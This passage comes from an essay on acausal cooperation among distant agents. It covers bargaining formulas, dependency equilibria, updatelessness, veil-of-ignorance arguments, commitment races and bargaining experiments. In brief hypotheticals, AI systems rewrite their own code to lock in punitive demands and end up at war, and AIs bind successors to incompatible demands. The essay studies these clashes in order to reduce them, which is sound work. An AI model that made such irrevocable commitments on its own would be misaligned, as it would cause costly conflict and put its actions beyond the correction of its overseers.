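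Influence can also be unequal, and the party with more of it is at a disadvantage in dividing the gains. If Alice's perceived influence is 90 points and Bob's is 30, the product is 1.35 and a deal is still possible. Alice would now accept anything above $1.11, and Bob would pay up to $1.50. The payment that equalises their expected gains falls from $2.33 to $1.32, so Alice's confidence in her influence reduces what she receives, much as Eli's impatience reduced his share of the dollar.

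If only one of the two has any influence, the product is zero and no deal is possible. This could happen between people on Earth and a distant superintelligence. Chi and Aldred suggest that such an agent might already know everything about us, including what we do. Its own choices could then give it no further evidence about ours.

With three parties, one-way influence can be enough for a deal to hold. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie can each pay $1 to give $3 to one of the others. Alice believes that paying would make Bob 50 percentage points likelier to pay, Bob believes the same about Charlie, and Charlie about Alice. If Alice were supposed to help Bob, Bob to help Charlie, and Charlie to help Alice, then Alice's payment would make Bob likelier to pay, but his $3 would go to Charlie. Alice should instead help Charlie, the one who influences her, as Chi and Aldred also conclude. If everyone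 follows this rule, Bob helps Alice, so paying $1 raises her chance of receiving his $3.

### Why agents with the same values matter

Finnveden then considers a very large universe. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible. Where she lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples, and where he lives, both cost $6. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each has a perceived influence of 10 percentage points, the product of their influences and these ratios is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 6 = 0.06, so no deal between the two of them is possible.

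Now suppose there are a million paperclip makers in Alice's position and a million staple makers in Bob's. Alice thinks that following the deal makes each of the other paperclip makers 20 percentage points more likely to follow it and each staple maker 10 points more likely. The staple makers have the corresponding beliefs.

Alice's own paperclip now hardly matters. If she follows the deal, she should expect about 200,000 more paperclip makers to give up a paperclip each, and 100,000 more staple makers to make *k* paperclips each instead of *k* staples. She comes out ahead if *k* is more than 2. If Bob follows the deal, he should expect 100,000 more paperclip makers to provide six staples each, and 200,000 more staple makers to give up *k* staples each. He comes out ahead if *k* is less than 3. If *k* is 2.5, Alice can expect 50,000 more paperclips and Bob 100,000 more staples.

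In general, let *c*₁₁ be the influence that paperclip makers think they have over each other, and *c*₂₂ the same for staple makers. A deal is possible when

(*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁)/(*c*₁₁ × *c*₂₂) × (*g*₁/*l*₂) × (*g*₂/*l*₁) > 1.

In the example, this is 0.01/0.04 × 6 = 1.5. Influence over agents with the same values is in the denominator because their sacrifices are losses for Alice too. If Alice were certain that all paperclip makers would do as she does, and Bob were equally certain about staple makers, the value would be 0.06 again.

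Only relative influence matters in this formula. If every influence in the example were a hundredth of its size, the result would still be 1.5. Finnveden expects the fraction formed by the four influences to be below 1 in any reasonable situation, since agents usually have more influence over those who are more like them. So the parties must be good enough at helping each other to make up for this low fraction.

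The number of agents on each side cancels out, because the terms can adjust to it. With ten million paperclip makers and still a million staple makers, each staple maker would have to provide between 20 and 30 paperclips instead of between 2 and 3, but would also have ten times as many agents making staples for it.

But the two sides have to agree on how many agents each side has. An agent who takes its own existence as evidence may reasonably conclude that agents like it are common, and both sides can reason this way. If each side thought it was twice as numerous as the other, the paperclip makers would ask for more than 4 paperclips from each staple maker, and the staple makers would each provide no more than 1.5.

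### A belief can support almost any deal

An ordinary equilibrium of best responses cannot describe these deals because, when values are additively separable, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own aims. Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for every combination of the parties' acts, under which no party would expect a better result on learning that it had departed from what the equilibrium prescribes. In the game where each player can take $1 or give the other $2, suppose there is a 99 percent chance that both give and a 1 percent chance that both take. A player who gives can then expect $2, and one who takes can expect $1, so giving is the better choice. The formal definition lets the small chance shrink towards zero, so it is an equilibrium for both players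 to give with certainty.

The concept excludes some kinds of cooperation. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally common types of player, and players of the same type always act alike. Each player can do something worth 2 to every player, including themselves, or something worth 3 to players of their own type and nothing to the rest. With one other player, a player can expect 4 from the generous act and 4.5 from the selfish one, even if the two types' choices are perfectly correlated. With ten other players, the generous act is better, by 22 to 18, because the expected gain from the others' generosity, 0.5 each, outweighs the player's own loss of 1.

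Treutlein proves that any outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every party at least as much as they would get if all of them pursued their own aims. This generalises an earlier result of Spohn's. The idea of the proof is to suppose that everyone is almost certain to follow some plan, with a tiny chance that everyone ignores it. A party that departs from the plan must then conclude that nobody else is following it either. The plan is at least as good for that party as no cooperation, so the party has no reason to depart from it.

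When Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, the equilibrium definition allows any return payment from $1 to $5. Even $4.90 is an equilibrium if Bob believes that sending $4.80 would mean that Alice had sent nothing. That belief is odd, but the definition doesn't require beliefs to be plausible. Finnveden's fixed influence of 50 points narrows the range to between $2 and $2.50.

Some deals that leave a party worse off than no cooperation are also dependency equilibria. Treutlein shows that the deal Ruth got under Carl's threat to attack is one, sustained by her belief that Carl will attack if she does anything else. So a dependency equilibrium shows only that some consistent set of beliefs would sustain a deal. Many deals meet this condition, and the parties still need a bargaining rule, or something else, to choose among them.

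Treutlein's definition also assumes that all parties have the same beliefs about what each act is evidence of. He calls this too restrictive unless something makes their beliefs agree, such as repeated dealings or mutual simulation.

### Believing that most others share one's values

Unequal beliefs can shrink the gains even when a deal is possible. In Treutlein's model, there are two types of agent with different values, and the types are equally common. But each agent takes its own type as a clue to everyone else's, so it thinks that any other agent has probability *p* of sharing its values. All agents have the same amount of resources, and they compromise according to Nash's rule. Treutlein's formulas lead to these gains, as a percentage of what each type can expect without a deal:

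| Belief that another agent shares one's values | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall so fast because agents respond to the belief in two ways. When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, each agent halves the weight it puts on what the other type might do for it. The compromise under Nash's rule also requires each agent to spend only 10 percent of its resources on the other type's aims, down from half. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease".

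The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. At *p* = 0.75, each agent spends a quarter of its resources on the other type's aims. An agent with a billion units then gives up only 1.4 percent of the utility it could produce for its own aims, while the other type's aims get 93 percent of the utility they would get from the full billion. Treutlein connects this case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which securing the gains from cooperation matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of them.

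These percentages depend on the choice of zero point, which in the logarithmic cases is the value of a single unit of resources. Comparing the table's rows is therefore safer than comparing its columns.

An agent may also doubt that agents of the other type reason as it does. Treutlein shows that, in his model, this doubt has the same effect as thinking there are fewer of them. If the types are equally common and all agents with my values reason as I do, but only a third of the others do, then I should use the row for 0.75.

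### Do similar reasoners mostly share values?

If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, which deals remain possible depends on how much more. Under Finnveden's formula for large worlds, a deal is possible only if the product of the parties' benefit-to-cost ratios is more than 4 when influence across values is half as strong as influence within them, or more than 100 when it is a tenth as strong.

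Jim Buhler argues for a similar view in detail in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, though he considers DiGiovanni's version better. ("Cause prio" is short for cause prioritisation, the choice of which problems to work on.) Buhler thinks that when two agents' decisions are correlated, this is mostly due to a shared origin, such as similar genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. But the same origin also shapes what the agents value. So many of the agents whose choices I have evidence about will want roughly what I want, and they are not a representative sample of all superrational agents.

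Buhler asks whether Alice, playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, would be more likely to make the same choice as herself before lunch or as a superrational agent picked at random from the universe. The random agent may accept the same theory of rational choice as Alice, but Buhler thinks the two would also have to process information in similar ways and have come across compatible evidence. Even Alice might respond differently to the same argument on another day, depending on her mood or who presented it.

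Buhler also considers a weaker position, in which Alice considers only correlated agents with different values and assumes that they are typical of superrational agents. He replies that these agents, too, must have come to reason as she does in one of a few specific ways, which will have influenced their values. To find out what they want, she would need to run simulations that would probably use more resources than she could gain. He accepts ECL in theory, but concludes that in practice people should keep pursuing their own values, because otherwise they are more likely to be exploited than to gain anything.

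The point about moods is weaker than it looks, because fragile correlations reduce Alice's influence both over agents who share her values and over those who don't. If both fall in proportion, the same deals remain possible. Even a small chance of influencing each agent can add up across many agents. Chi and Aldred quote an analogy of Oesterheld's, in which each ball drawn from a box of a million has a one in a thousand chance of being blue. If the draws are independent, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. This argument fails if Alice thinks she probably influences nobody but has a small chance of influencing everyone.

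Buhler's argument about origins is stronger because it concerns relative influence. He notes that the gains might still be large if there are enormously or infinitely many correlated agents. But an enormous universe multiplies the losses of agents who share Alice's values as well as the gains from everyone else, so it can't make a bad deal good.

Agents with a common origin can still have different values. People with the same upbringing and education disagree about many things, including animals and charity, so a pair like Victoria and Paul could reason alike and still have something to trade. Chi and Aldred also hope that even a narrow set of correlated agents will have values roughly representative of a much wider set, such as all civilisations that arose through evolution. Buhler denies this, and neither side has any data on distant agents.

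Estimates of what is at stake therefore differ widely. Oesterheld told Chi and Aldred that if he and agents in similar situations act on ECL, his values benefit about as much as if they had 1.5 to 5 times the resources behind them. CLR says in its *Overview* of work on ECL that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

Alice and Bob may also disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated, with no way to find out who is right. Alice could in principle check a prediction that Bob will cooperate, but if she doesn't cooperate herself, she can't check whether he would have cooperated had she done so.

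Suppose Alice can again pay $1 to give Bob $5. She thinks her influence over him is 30 points, while he thinks that both influences are 50 points and that she agrees. A payment of $2.33 from Bob is worth only $0.70 to her, so she keeps her dollar. Bob sends the $2.33 and gets nothing. Even if he later found out what she did, he would not learn that he was wrong about the correlation, because one party can easily cooperate while the other does not when the correlation is 50 points. Alice would not learn whether her estimate was too low.

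Experience corrects a belief about what would happen under some condition only when that condition turns out to be true, and an agent takes only one of the many acts it could choose. Two agents can therefore be excellent at predicting what actually happens and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

Parties in contact could compare their reasoning or occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens. Neither method helps agents who never observe each other. Random experiments can also upset cooperation that already works. The best ways of predicting how complicated reasoners behave may be much the same everywhere, which gives some reason for optimism, because agents who discover them might also agree about correlations. But this is a further assumption, since agents could agree on every testable fact and still disagree about correlations.

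### Guessing what the others believe

To find a deal, Bob also has to know how much influence Alice thinks she has, and Alice has to know that he knows. Finnveden assumes that all this is common knowledge, which he lists among the problems with his proposal. He asks whether the procedure still works when everyone is making wild guesses about each other's beliefs, including their beliefs about beliefs. He also wonders whether a human's rough attempt at the procedure is evidence that more sophisticated agents will carry out a far more refined version.

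A small doubt can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a perceived influence of 50 points, but Bob thinks there is an even chance that Alice's is only 40. If it were 40, she would need more than $2.50, which is more than he would ever pay. He should therefore count on influencing her only if her perceived influence is 50. This halves his own influence to 25 points, so her help is worth at most $1.25 to him, but she needs at least $2.

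Agents may disagree about what would happen without a deal. Chi and Aldred describe an agent who can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost, or give us nothing. We can send this agent any amount. We might assume that without a deal it would give us $1, while it assumes that it would give us nothing. If each side has an influence of 50 points and wants equal expected gains, we would send $3.67 and the agent would expect $4. The misunderstanding does little harm here, because the agent would benefit from any payment above $2.

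Chi and Aldred mention an unpublished argument that differences in the agents' options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. Their best guess is that such problems reduce the value of cooperating but don't make it negligible. Finnveden is also optimistic that a deal can hold despite considerable variation and uncertainty, though he expects fair deals to be harder to find.

Whether an unequal deal survives depends largely on how much there is to gain. If Alice's dollar gave Bob $50 instead of $5, any payment between $2 and $25 would benefit both, and Bob's doubt about her influence would no longer prevent a deal. But they would have more to disagree about, because equal expected gains would require a payment of $17.33, while Nash's rule would set it at $13.50. That is a difference of $3.83, compared with 8 cents when her dollar gave Bob only $5.

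## Should the terms be fixed before anyone knows whom they favour?

The parties in the last few examples already know what they own and what they want when they look for a deal. If they settled the terms before learning some of this, they could sometimes agree on deals that one of them would refuse later. Oesterheld gives the example of a machine that makes cake.

### The remote-controlled cake maker

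Two agents, Sam and Vera, have opposite tastes. A unit of strawberry cake is worth 2 to Sam and 1 to Vera, and a unit of vanilla cake is worth 1 to Sam and 2 to Vera. Tomorrow each will receive two buttons and can press only one of them. One button makes a machine send its owner one unit of cake, and the other makes it send 1.2 units to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, which they will learn tomorrow before they press anything. They can't communicate, but they reason in the same way about cooperation.

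Suppose the machine turns out to make vanilla. If both press the button for themselves, Sam gets 1 and Vera gets 2. If each sends cake to the other, Sam gets 1.2 and Vera gets 2.4. Once they know the flavour, this is the natural deal. Their positions are identical when measured in cake, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select this swap.

Today, however, they could agree to maximise the plain sum of their utilities. If the machine then made vanilla, Vera would keep her unit and Sam would send her 1.2 more, because a unit of vanilla adds 2 to the sum when she eats it and only 1 when he does. She would get 4.4 and he would get nothing. If the machine made strawberry, Sam would get 4.4 and Vera nothing.

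| Terms | Sam and Vera get, if vanilla | Sam and Vera get, if strawberry | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Set after they know the flavour | 1.2 and 2.4 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Set before they know the flavour | 0 and 4.4 | 4.4 and 0 | 2.2 |

If the flavours are equally likely, both agents do best on average by fixing the terms today, even though one of them will end up with nothing. The early terms work like a trade of vanilla for strawberry. Tomorrow there will be only one flavour, so Vera will have nothing to offer Sam in return for his vanilla.

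### Choosing behind a veil

Harsanyi used a similar idea in the 1950s to argue for giving everyone equal weight, and Rawls later made it famous as the "original position". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their personal characteristics and their conceptions of a good life. Sam and Vera know both about themselves. They lack only one fact, which is about the machine, and their ignorance of it is real rather than imagined.

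Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to choose behind the veil. As *Original Position Arguments* explains, Harsanyi thought that people in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally probable and maximise their expected utility. Rawls favoured the principles that are best for whoever ends up worst off. Someone might know that the machine makes vanilla, but not whether she will be Sam or Vera. On Harsanyi's view, she should prefer utilities of 0 and 4.4, which average 2.2, to the swap's 1.2 and 2.4, which average 1.8. Rawls's standard, applied to these utilities, favours the swap because the worse position gives her 1.2 instead of 0.

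A thicker veil can change the result much more. For the millionaire and the beggar, equal weights give an average utility of 7.74, compared with 6.77 under Nash's rule and 5.47 without a deal. Someone with an even chance of being either person should therefore choose equal weights, but the millionaire knows who she is and would refuse them. To use a veil in a bargain, the parties would first have to agree on how much it hides.

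In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) used a condition called linearity, which requires a rule to give the same expected utilities whether the parties apply it before or after an uncertainty is resolved. He proved that any Pareto optimal rule that meets this condition must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a sum of utilities. For example, if Sam and Vera keep the same scale and maximise the plain sum, they can each expect 2.2 whenever they do the calculation.

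A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody can expect to do worse when the parties apply the rule early. Myerson proved that any rule that is concave, Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The equal-gains rule would give Sam and Vera an average of 1.76 each if they applied it after learning the flavour, and 2.2 if they applied it before.

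Sam and Vera also both gain from settling early under Nash's rule, but settling early doesn't always benefit both sides. Suppose two firms face two equally likely situations. In one, the only possible deal gives the first firm a gain of 4 and the second a gain of 1. In the other, they can divide a gain of 2 however they like. If they wait, Nash's rule divides the 2 equally, so the firms can expect gains of 2.5 and 1. If they apply the rule to their expected gains beforehand, the second firm gets the whole 2, because the resulting expected gains of 2 and 1.5 have a larger product. The first firm would therefore rather wait, so the firms would first have to bargain over when to settle.

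### Will the loser ask for another toss?

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Binmore (2007) traces human ideas of fairness back to food sharing. Two people who forage separately will each have good and bad days. Before they set out, neither knows who will be lucky, so both can gain from agreeing that whoever finds food will share it. If they see each other often, they don't need a court to enforce this, because someone who refuses to share may be refused food on a later bad day.

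The early terms in the cake problem could hold for the same reason if Sam and Vera received a new machine every week. Suppose that if either broke the terms, both would press the button for themselves from then on. In a bad week, the unlucky agent would gain 1 by keeping the cake but lose an average of 0.7 in each later week. Honouring the terms is worthwhile if there is always at least a 59 percent chance of another week.

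In the original position, by contrast, people have to imagine that they could turn out to be somebody else. In Binmore's example, Adam has to pretend that he might be Eve, although he knows he can't be. If a deal treats Adam badly because he is Adam, he can't look forward to better days as an unlucky forager can.

In *Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls*, Binmore pictures the veil as an imaginary coin toss that decides who will be Adam and who will be Eve. If nobody enforces the result, the loser can ask for another toss, so a deal survives only if each player expects the same payoff however the coin lands. Binmore concludes that Harsanyi's reasoning leads to a utilitarian deal if an outside power enforces it, but to an egalitarian one if nobody does. The egalitarian result is close to Rawls's conclusion, but it doesn't require his assumption that people behind the veil should consider only the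 worst case.

If Sam and Vera apply this condition to their gains over acting alone, each can gain 0.26 whichever flavour the machine makes. Under the early terms, each would gain 0.7 on average. Being able to bind themselves therefore adds an average of 0.44 each, which is more than the 0.26 they can gain without it.

Rawls thought people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions, and Harsanyi relied on moral commitment. Binmore (2006) calls this wishful thinking in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*. He assumes that people will cheat whenever they have a motive to, and he thinks rational players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Superrational agents would cooperate there, so his argument may not apply to them.

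But superrationality alone doesn't make Sam keep the early terms. Once he knows that the machine makes vanilla, he can reason that if he abandons those terms, Vera will probably do the same, since she thinks as he does. They would then swap, and he would get 1.2 instead of nothing.

### Honouring the early terms

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have committed to before learning certain facts about its own position, so it would not reopen the terms. Sam would send Vera his 1.2 units of vanilla because, before he knew the flavour, sending cake to whoever likes it more was the best policy for him. Two updateless agents can expect 2.2 each, while two who reconsider after learning the flavour can expect 1.8. Oesterheld therefore thinks agents should commit in advance to being updateless, even though this brings a substantial chance of a loss.

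This is a good reason for Sam to bind himself today if he can. It is less clear what he should do tomorrow if he hasn't. He could agree that committing would have been wise but point out that he never did. In his second post for CLR, Gloor mentions a stronger and more disputed form of updatelessness that doesn't depend on an earlier commitment. On that view, Sam should send the cake even if he first thinks about the problem after learning the flavour.

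Gloor gives the example of sharing a pizza with his brother. Half each would ordinarily be fair, but suppose Gloor is much hungrier and likes pizza more. His brother could just as easily have been the hungrier one. If they had agreed on a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, they might both have wanted that person to get more, since the extra pizza would be worth more to him. An updateless brother would follow that rule and accept the smaller share, even if they had never discussed it.

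The pizza example shows why it matters how far back an agent goes. One brother may have liked pizza more for as long as either can remember, so they may never have been able to make this agreement without knowing whom it favoured. For cooperation across a large universe, Gloor considers going back to the moment when someone first understood the case for updatelessness. A more extreme option is to go back to what an agent would believe before working out even the logical consequences of what it knows, though Gloor admits he doesn't understand how that would work.

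Gloor thinks nothing short of this extreme is a true original position. Even people who have barely thought about the subject probably have a rough idea whether updateless terms would favour their values. Someone who commits because she suspects the terms will favour her values can't expect people who suspect the opposite to commit too. Gloor also doubts that humans could keep such a commitment after finding out that they had lost. At most, he would commit to honouring early terms if he later concluded that agreeing to them would have been rational at the time.

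In the cake maker example, Sam prefers the early terms to waiting as long as he thinks the chance of vanilla is below 62.5 percent, so a slight suspicion that he will lose needn't put him off. If the chance is 70 percent, he can expect 1.32 from the early terms and 1.56 from waiting. Both agents could still gain from different early terms, such as Sam pressing the button for himself 40 percent of the time if the machine makes vanilla. He could then expect 1.60 and Vera 2.41, compared with 1.56 and 2.04 from waiting. But any figure between about 35 and 61 percent would leave both better off than waiting, so they would again have to guess which division the other had in mind.

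Gloor's worry about correlation applies even to weaker hunches. With a hunch of 55 percent, both agents should still want the original terms, but Vera might accept them eagerly while Sam thinks hard about the risk, so her decision would be poor evidence of his.

Oesterheld doubts that new knowledge would change the weights in a universe-wide compromise by much once people have accounted for a few basic factors. To revise them, an agent would need to know what decisions its cooperators face in many distant places and how those decisions affect each value system. Weights that are bad for an agent's values here may be good for them elsewhere. Much could also depend on open questions, such as whether civilisations can create new universes in laboratories or whether fundamental physics involves suffering. If he is right, updateless and ordinary agents would use nearly the same weights. This doesn't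 fully answer Gloor, because an impression too vague to justify new weights could still make someone reluctant to commit.

Information that did shift the weights could be harmful. If Sam and Vera learned the flavour before settling their terms, each would get 0.4 less on average. They would be like homeowners who learn whose house will burn down before they agree to insure each other. Oesterheld concludes that it would be important to persuade superrational agents to become updateless before they come across such information.

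### Racing to commit first

Sam and Vera benefit from committing before they know who will be lucky, and they want to commit to the same terms. But when agents want different terms, each may try to commit before learning what the other has committed to. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can end in disaster.

Ana and Ben can again earn $20 each alone or $100 together. If neither commits to a share, they split the $100 equally. If Ana irrevocably commits to taking $60, and Ben finds out while he is still free to choose, his best choice is to accept $40. But if both commit to $60, they can't make a deal and get $20 each. Ana gains on average by committing if the chance that Ben has already committed is, as she sees it, less than one third. The same reasoning applies to Ben. If each commits with a probability of one third, they fail to make a deal one time in nine,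 and each gets only $46.67 on average.

Kokotajlo considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. Such agents give in to any commitment they learn about in time, so others have a reason to bind themselves first. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment while still able to adapt, regardless of which commitment was made earlier by the clock. For distant agents who can only work out each other's decisions by reasoning, thinking longer can be a disadvantage, because an agent may discover a commitment it would have been better off not knowing about. This tempts agents to commit before they have thought carefully.

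Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thinks agents will want to do it as early as possible. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he wasn't able to commit to anything. Artificial agents might be able to commit by changing their own code. In one of his examples, two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later, they end up at war.

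The owners of the six cakes could get into similar trouble. If each refused any deal that gave them less than their favourite rule would, they would need gains of 2.06, 3.67 and 1.57, and no division provides all three. Everybody still gained when they sent out boxes according to different rules, so the damage comes from refusing to accept anything else.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this, because they face pressure to commit early, before they are wise enough to foresee it and make more sensible commitments. He isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

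Yudkowsky's method of sometimes refusing greedy offers can't deter someone who has already made an irrevocable demand without considering how others would respond. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent agent could resist the influence of others by making its own commitment before simulating them. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The proposal might still keep a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

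One result is more hopeful for parties who bargain repeatedly. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) studies two players who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or give up some payoff to commit to a demand, and incompatible demands destroy that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they use the last period's division without a conflict. When the players are patient and committing takes little payoff, in some equilibria they commit to fair demands in almost every period and waste very little. But the model may have other equilibria, and agents who bargain only once have no earlier division to fall back on.

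DiGiovanni works on reducing the harm from clashing commitments. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Because commitments take time to verify, both may do this before either learns of the other's commitment. A safe Pareto improvement makes all parties better off by changing how they bargain, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two sides that would otherwise fight a war might agree to accept the result of a simulated one.

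DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. This could help parties in very unequal positions, since the weaker side wouldn't have to win the argument about fairness first. But the parties have to allow for such a change when they make their other commitments, and an agent rushing to commit first might not.

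## Are ordinary ideas of fairness enough to settle an unequal bargain?

Most people have never studied game theory, yet they settle unequal bargains every day. Their intuitions about fairness seem to be enough in most negotiations, so Oesterheld expects similar intuitions to secure many of the benefits of cooperating with distant agents. A formal solution, such as maximizing the Nash product, wouldn't be enough by itself, because it requires the parties' utility functions and we can't write down even our own.

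### Rules of thumb

Oesterheld gives seven informal rules, starting with the least demanding. If something is only mildly useful to an agent but very valuable to people with other prominent values, the agent should make sure they get it, and should not hurt them for a small gain. When similar numbers of cooperators are on each side of an issue, neither side should spend anything on it. Rebecca and Christopher achieved this by sending their money to Oxfam. Agents should look for actions that serve many values at once, and try to increase the total gains instead of their own share. Two more rules favour values for which a decision matters a lot and values that an agent can rarely serve. The most demanding rule is to ask whether cooperators with other values would plausibly reach the same decision.

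The first rule can go badly wrong if the players follow no other rule. In the cake problem, giving each cake to whoever values it most produces the same division as maximising the plain sum, which leaves player 3 with nothing.

The last rule excludes this mistake, because player 3 would be unlikely to arrive at a plan that leaves him without cake. Most people would also see that player 2 should send him some vanilla. But neither the rule nor this intuition determines whether she should send one and a half cakes or two, both of which would leave everyone better off than at the start.

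In his second post for CLR, Gloor proposes a longer procedure for people who want to cooperate with distant agents. They start with the value systems they can observe on Earth, and weight each by how many of its supporters take this kind of cooperation seriously and how influential those supporters are. They then even out the weights somewhat, because some views may be common there only because of historical accidents. Surveys of people's moral intuitions could help with this.

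The next step is to find out which projects would help each value system most, ideally by asking its supporters. People then adjust the projects so that they do less harm to other values or more good for them. Values that lose a lot in these adjustments get extra weight. Finally, each person works on whatever they are unusually good at compared with others interested in cooperating. If several projects qualify, they make a weighted random choice among them. One version that Gloor recommends is to spend an hour a month thinking about how to benefit a randomly chosen value system, since the first hour is likely to turn up the easiest opportunities.

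Choosing a cause at random is hard because it requires accepting the result even when it is embarrassing. Someone who would ignore such a result hasn't given the embarrassing cause a chance, and can't expect similar reasoners elsewhere to give that person's own cause a chance.

Gloor admits that many of these steps rely on intuition. He hopes that if people sincerely look for what is best for the compromise as a whole, their mistakes will be as likely to favour any given value system as to hurt it. This won't be true if people tend to make mistakes in their own favour.

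### Following a different rule from the one you think you follow

Gloor calls one such mistake superrationalizing, which happens when people act on a different rule from the one they think they are following. The Straightforwardists have popular aims, which tempt them to think crudely about compromise. They believe their rule is "keep it simple", but it is closer to "reason in whatever way suits your own values". If everyone follows that second rule, the Straightforwardists won't get the help they expect.

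The Complicatedists, whose aims are unusual and hard to serve, can make the same mistake. They worry that others will overlook them, so they put most of their effort into Supercomplicatedism, which has even fewer supporters and even more complicated aims. They think they are following the rule "take special care of neglected values", but they adopted it because their own values were at risk of neglect, and the Straightforwardists have no such reason to adopt it.

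Ordinary ideas of fairness can also make agents too trusting. Suppose the Complicatedists put all their resources into a popular project that does nothing for their own values. They expect that if they work diligently for the common good, others will too, and whoever is well placed to help Complicatedism will notice and do so. But they never checked whether they were well placed to help some rare value system, so they have little reason to think that people who benefit from the popular project will look for such opportunities.

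Gloor tentatively concludes that working on shared priorities is less risky than trades in which each side does what it is best at, especially when the shared project also helps one's own values. If so, agents who share few priorities with others are at a disadvantage.

An experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how easily people's positions affect their ideas of fairness. Pairs of participants tried to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same case file, but some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading it, and others afterwards. When participants knew their roles before reading, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned their roles afterwards. Plaintiffs and defendants who knew their side as they read seem to have formed different ideas of what was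 fair.

### Equal chances or equal money

According to Alvin Roth's review *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, some economists have argued since at least Francis Edgeworth in 1881 that theory can't determine the outcome of pure bargaining. Early experiments could do little to settle this because experimenters assumed that utility was the same as money, so theorists could blame any failed prediction on the participants' attitudes to risk.

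In 1979, Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem by having pairs of people bargain over lottery tickets. Someone with 60 percent of the tickets had a 60 percent chance of winning a prize and otherwise got nothing. If the pair failed to agree, neither could win. Because each person had only two possible results, their chance of winning could serve as their utility, however cautious they were.

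In some games both prizes were $1, while in others one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each player half the tickets in both cases, because changing the size of a prize changes only the units in which that player's utility is measured. The players would have equal expected winnings, about 94 cents each, if the one with the smaller prize got 75 percent of the tickets.

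When players knew only their own prize, or when the prizes were equal, they nearly always settled close to half the tickets each, even when the experimenters prevented one player from getting more than 60 percent. That limit should have reduced the player's share to 37.5 percent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but it makes no difference under Nash's rule. When both players knew that the prizes were unequal, agreements clustered around either an equal split of the tickets or a split that equalised the expected money.

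Under either formal rule, knowing the prizes shouldn't matter. In a 1981 follow-up, Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan tested whether any visible inequality would have the same effect. They stated the prizes in chips that had different cash values for the two players. Each player knew how many chips both could win, but not what the other's chips were worth. This information had no comparable effect, and agreements stayed close to an equal split of the tickets. People seem to treat equal money as a standard of fairness, but not equal numbers of an arbitrary token. Agents from different civilisations may have no shared measure like money.

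Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what each player knew. One player could win $20 and the other $5. The most important factor was whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Those who did often held out for closer to 80 percent of the tickets, which would equalise the expected money. About a third of pairs failed to agree when the $5 player knew both prizes but the $20 player knew only their own and didn't know the other was better informed. In that case, the $20 player would have had little reason to see such a demand as fair.

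In this series of experiments, 10 to 20 percent of pairs usually failed to agree, even though failing meant that neither player could win a prize. The failures seem to come from disagreement over which standard to use. If the $5 player insists on 80 percent of the tickets and the $20 player insists on half, together they claim 130 percent. Even pairs that agreed tended to hold out, and a large majority of agreements came just before the deadline.

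### How far people use their bargaining power

In 1989, Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the theory that an outside option sets only a minimum for a party's share. Two players took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by 10 percent after each rejected offer. The second player's outside option was to leave and receive nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version of the game.

The theory of bargaining power predicts that the second player will get about £3.32 with no option or an option of £2, and £4 with an option of £4. If the players instead used the option as the disagreement point and split the rest equally, the second player would get £4.50 with an option of £2 and £5.50 with an option of £4. The actual agreements fitted the first prediction better. An equal split of the whole sum, £3.50 each, is also close to that prediction when the second player has no option or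 an option of £2, so here a simple idea of fairness and the theory of bargaining power mostly predict similar payoffs.

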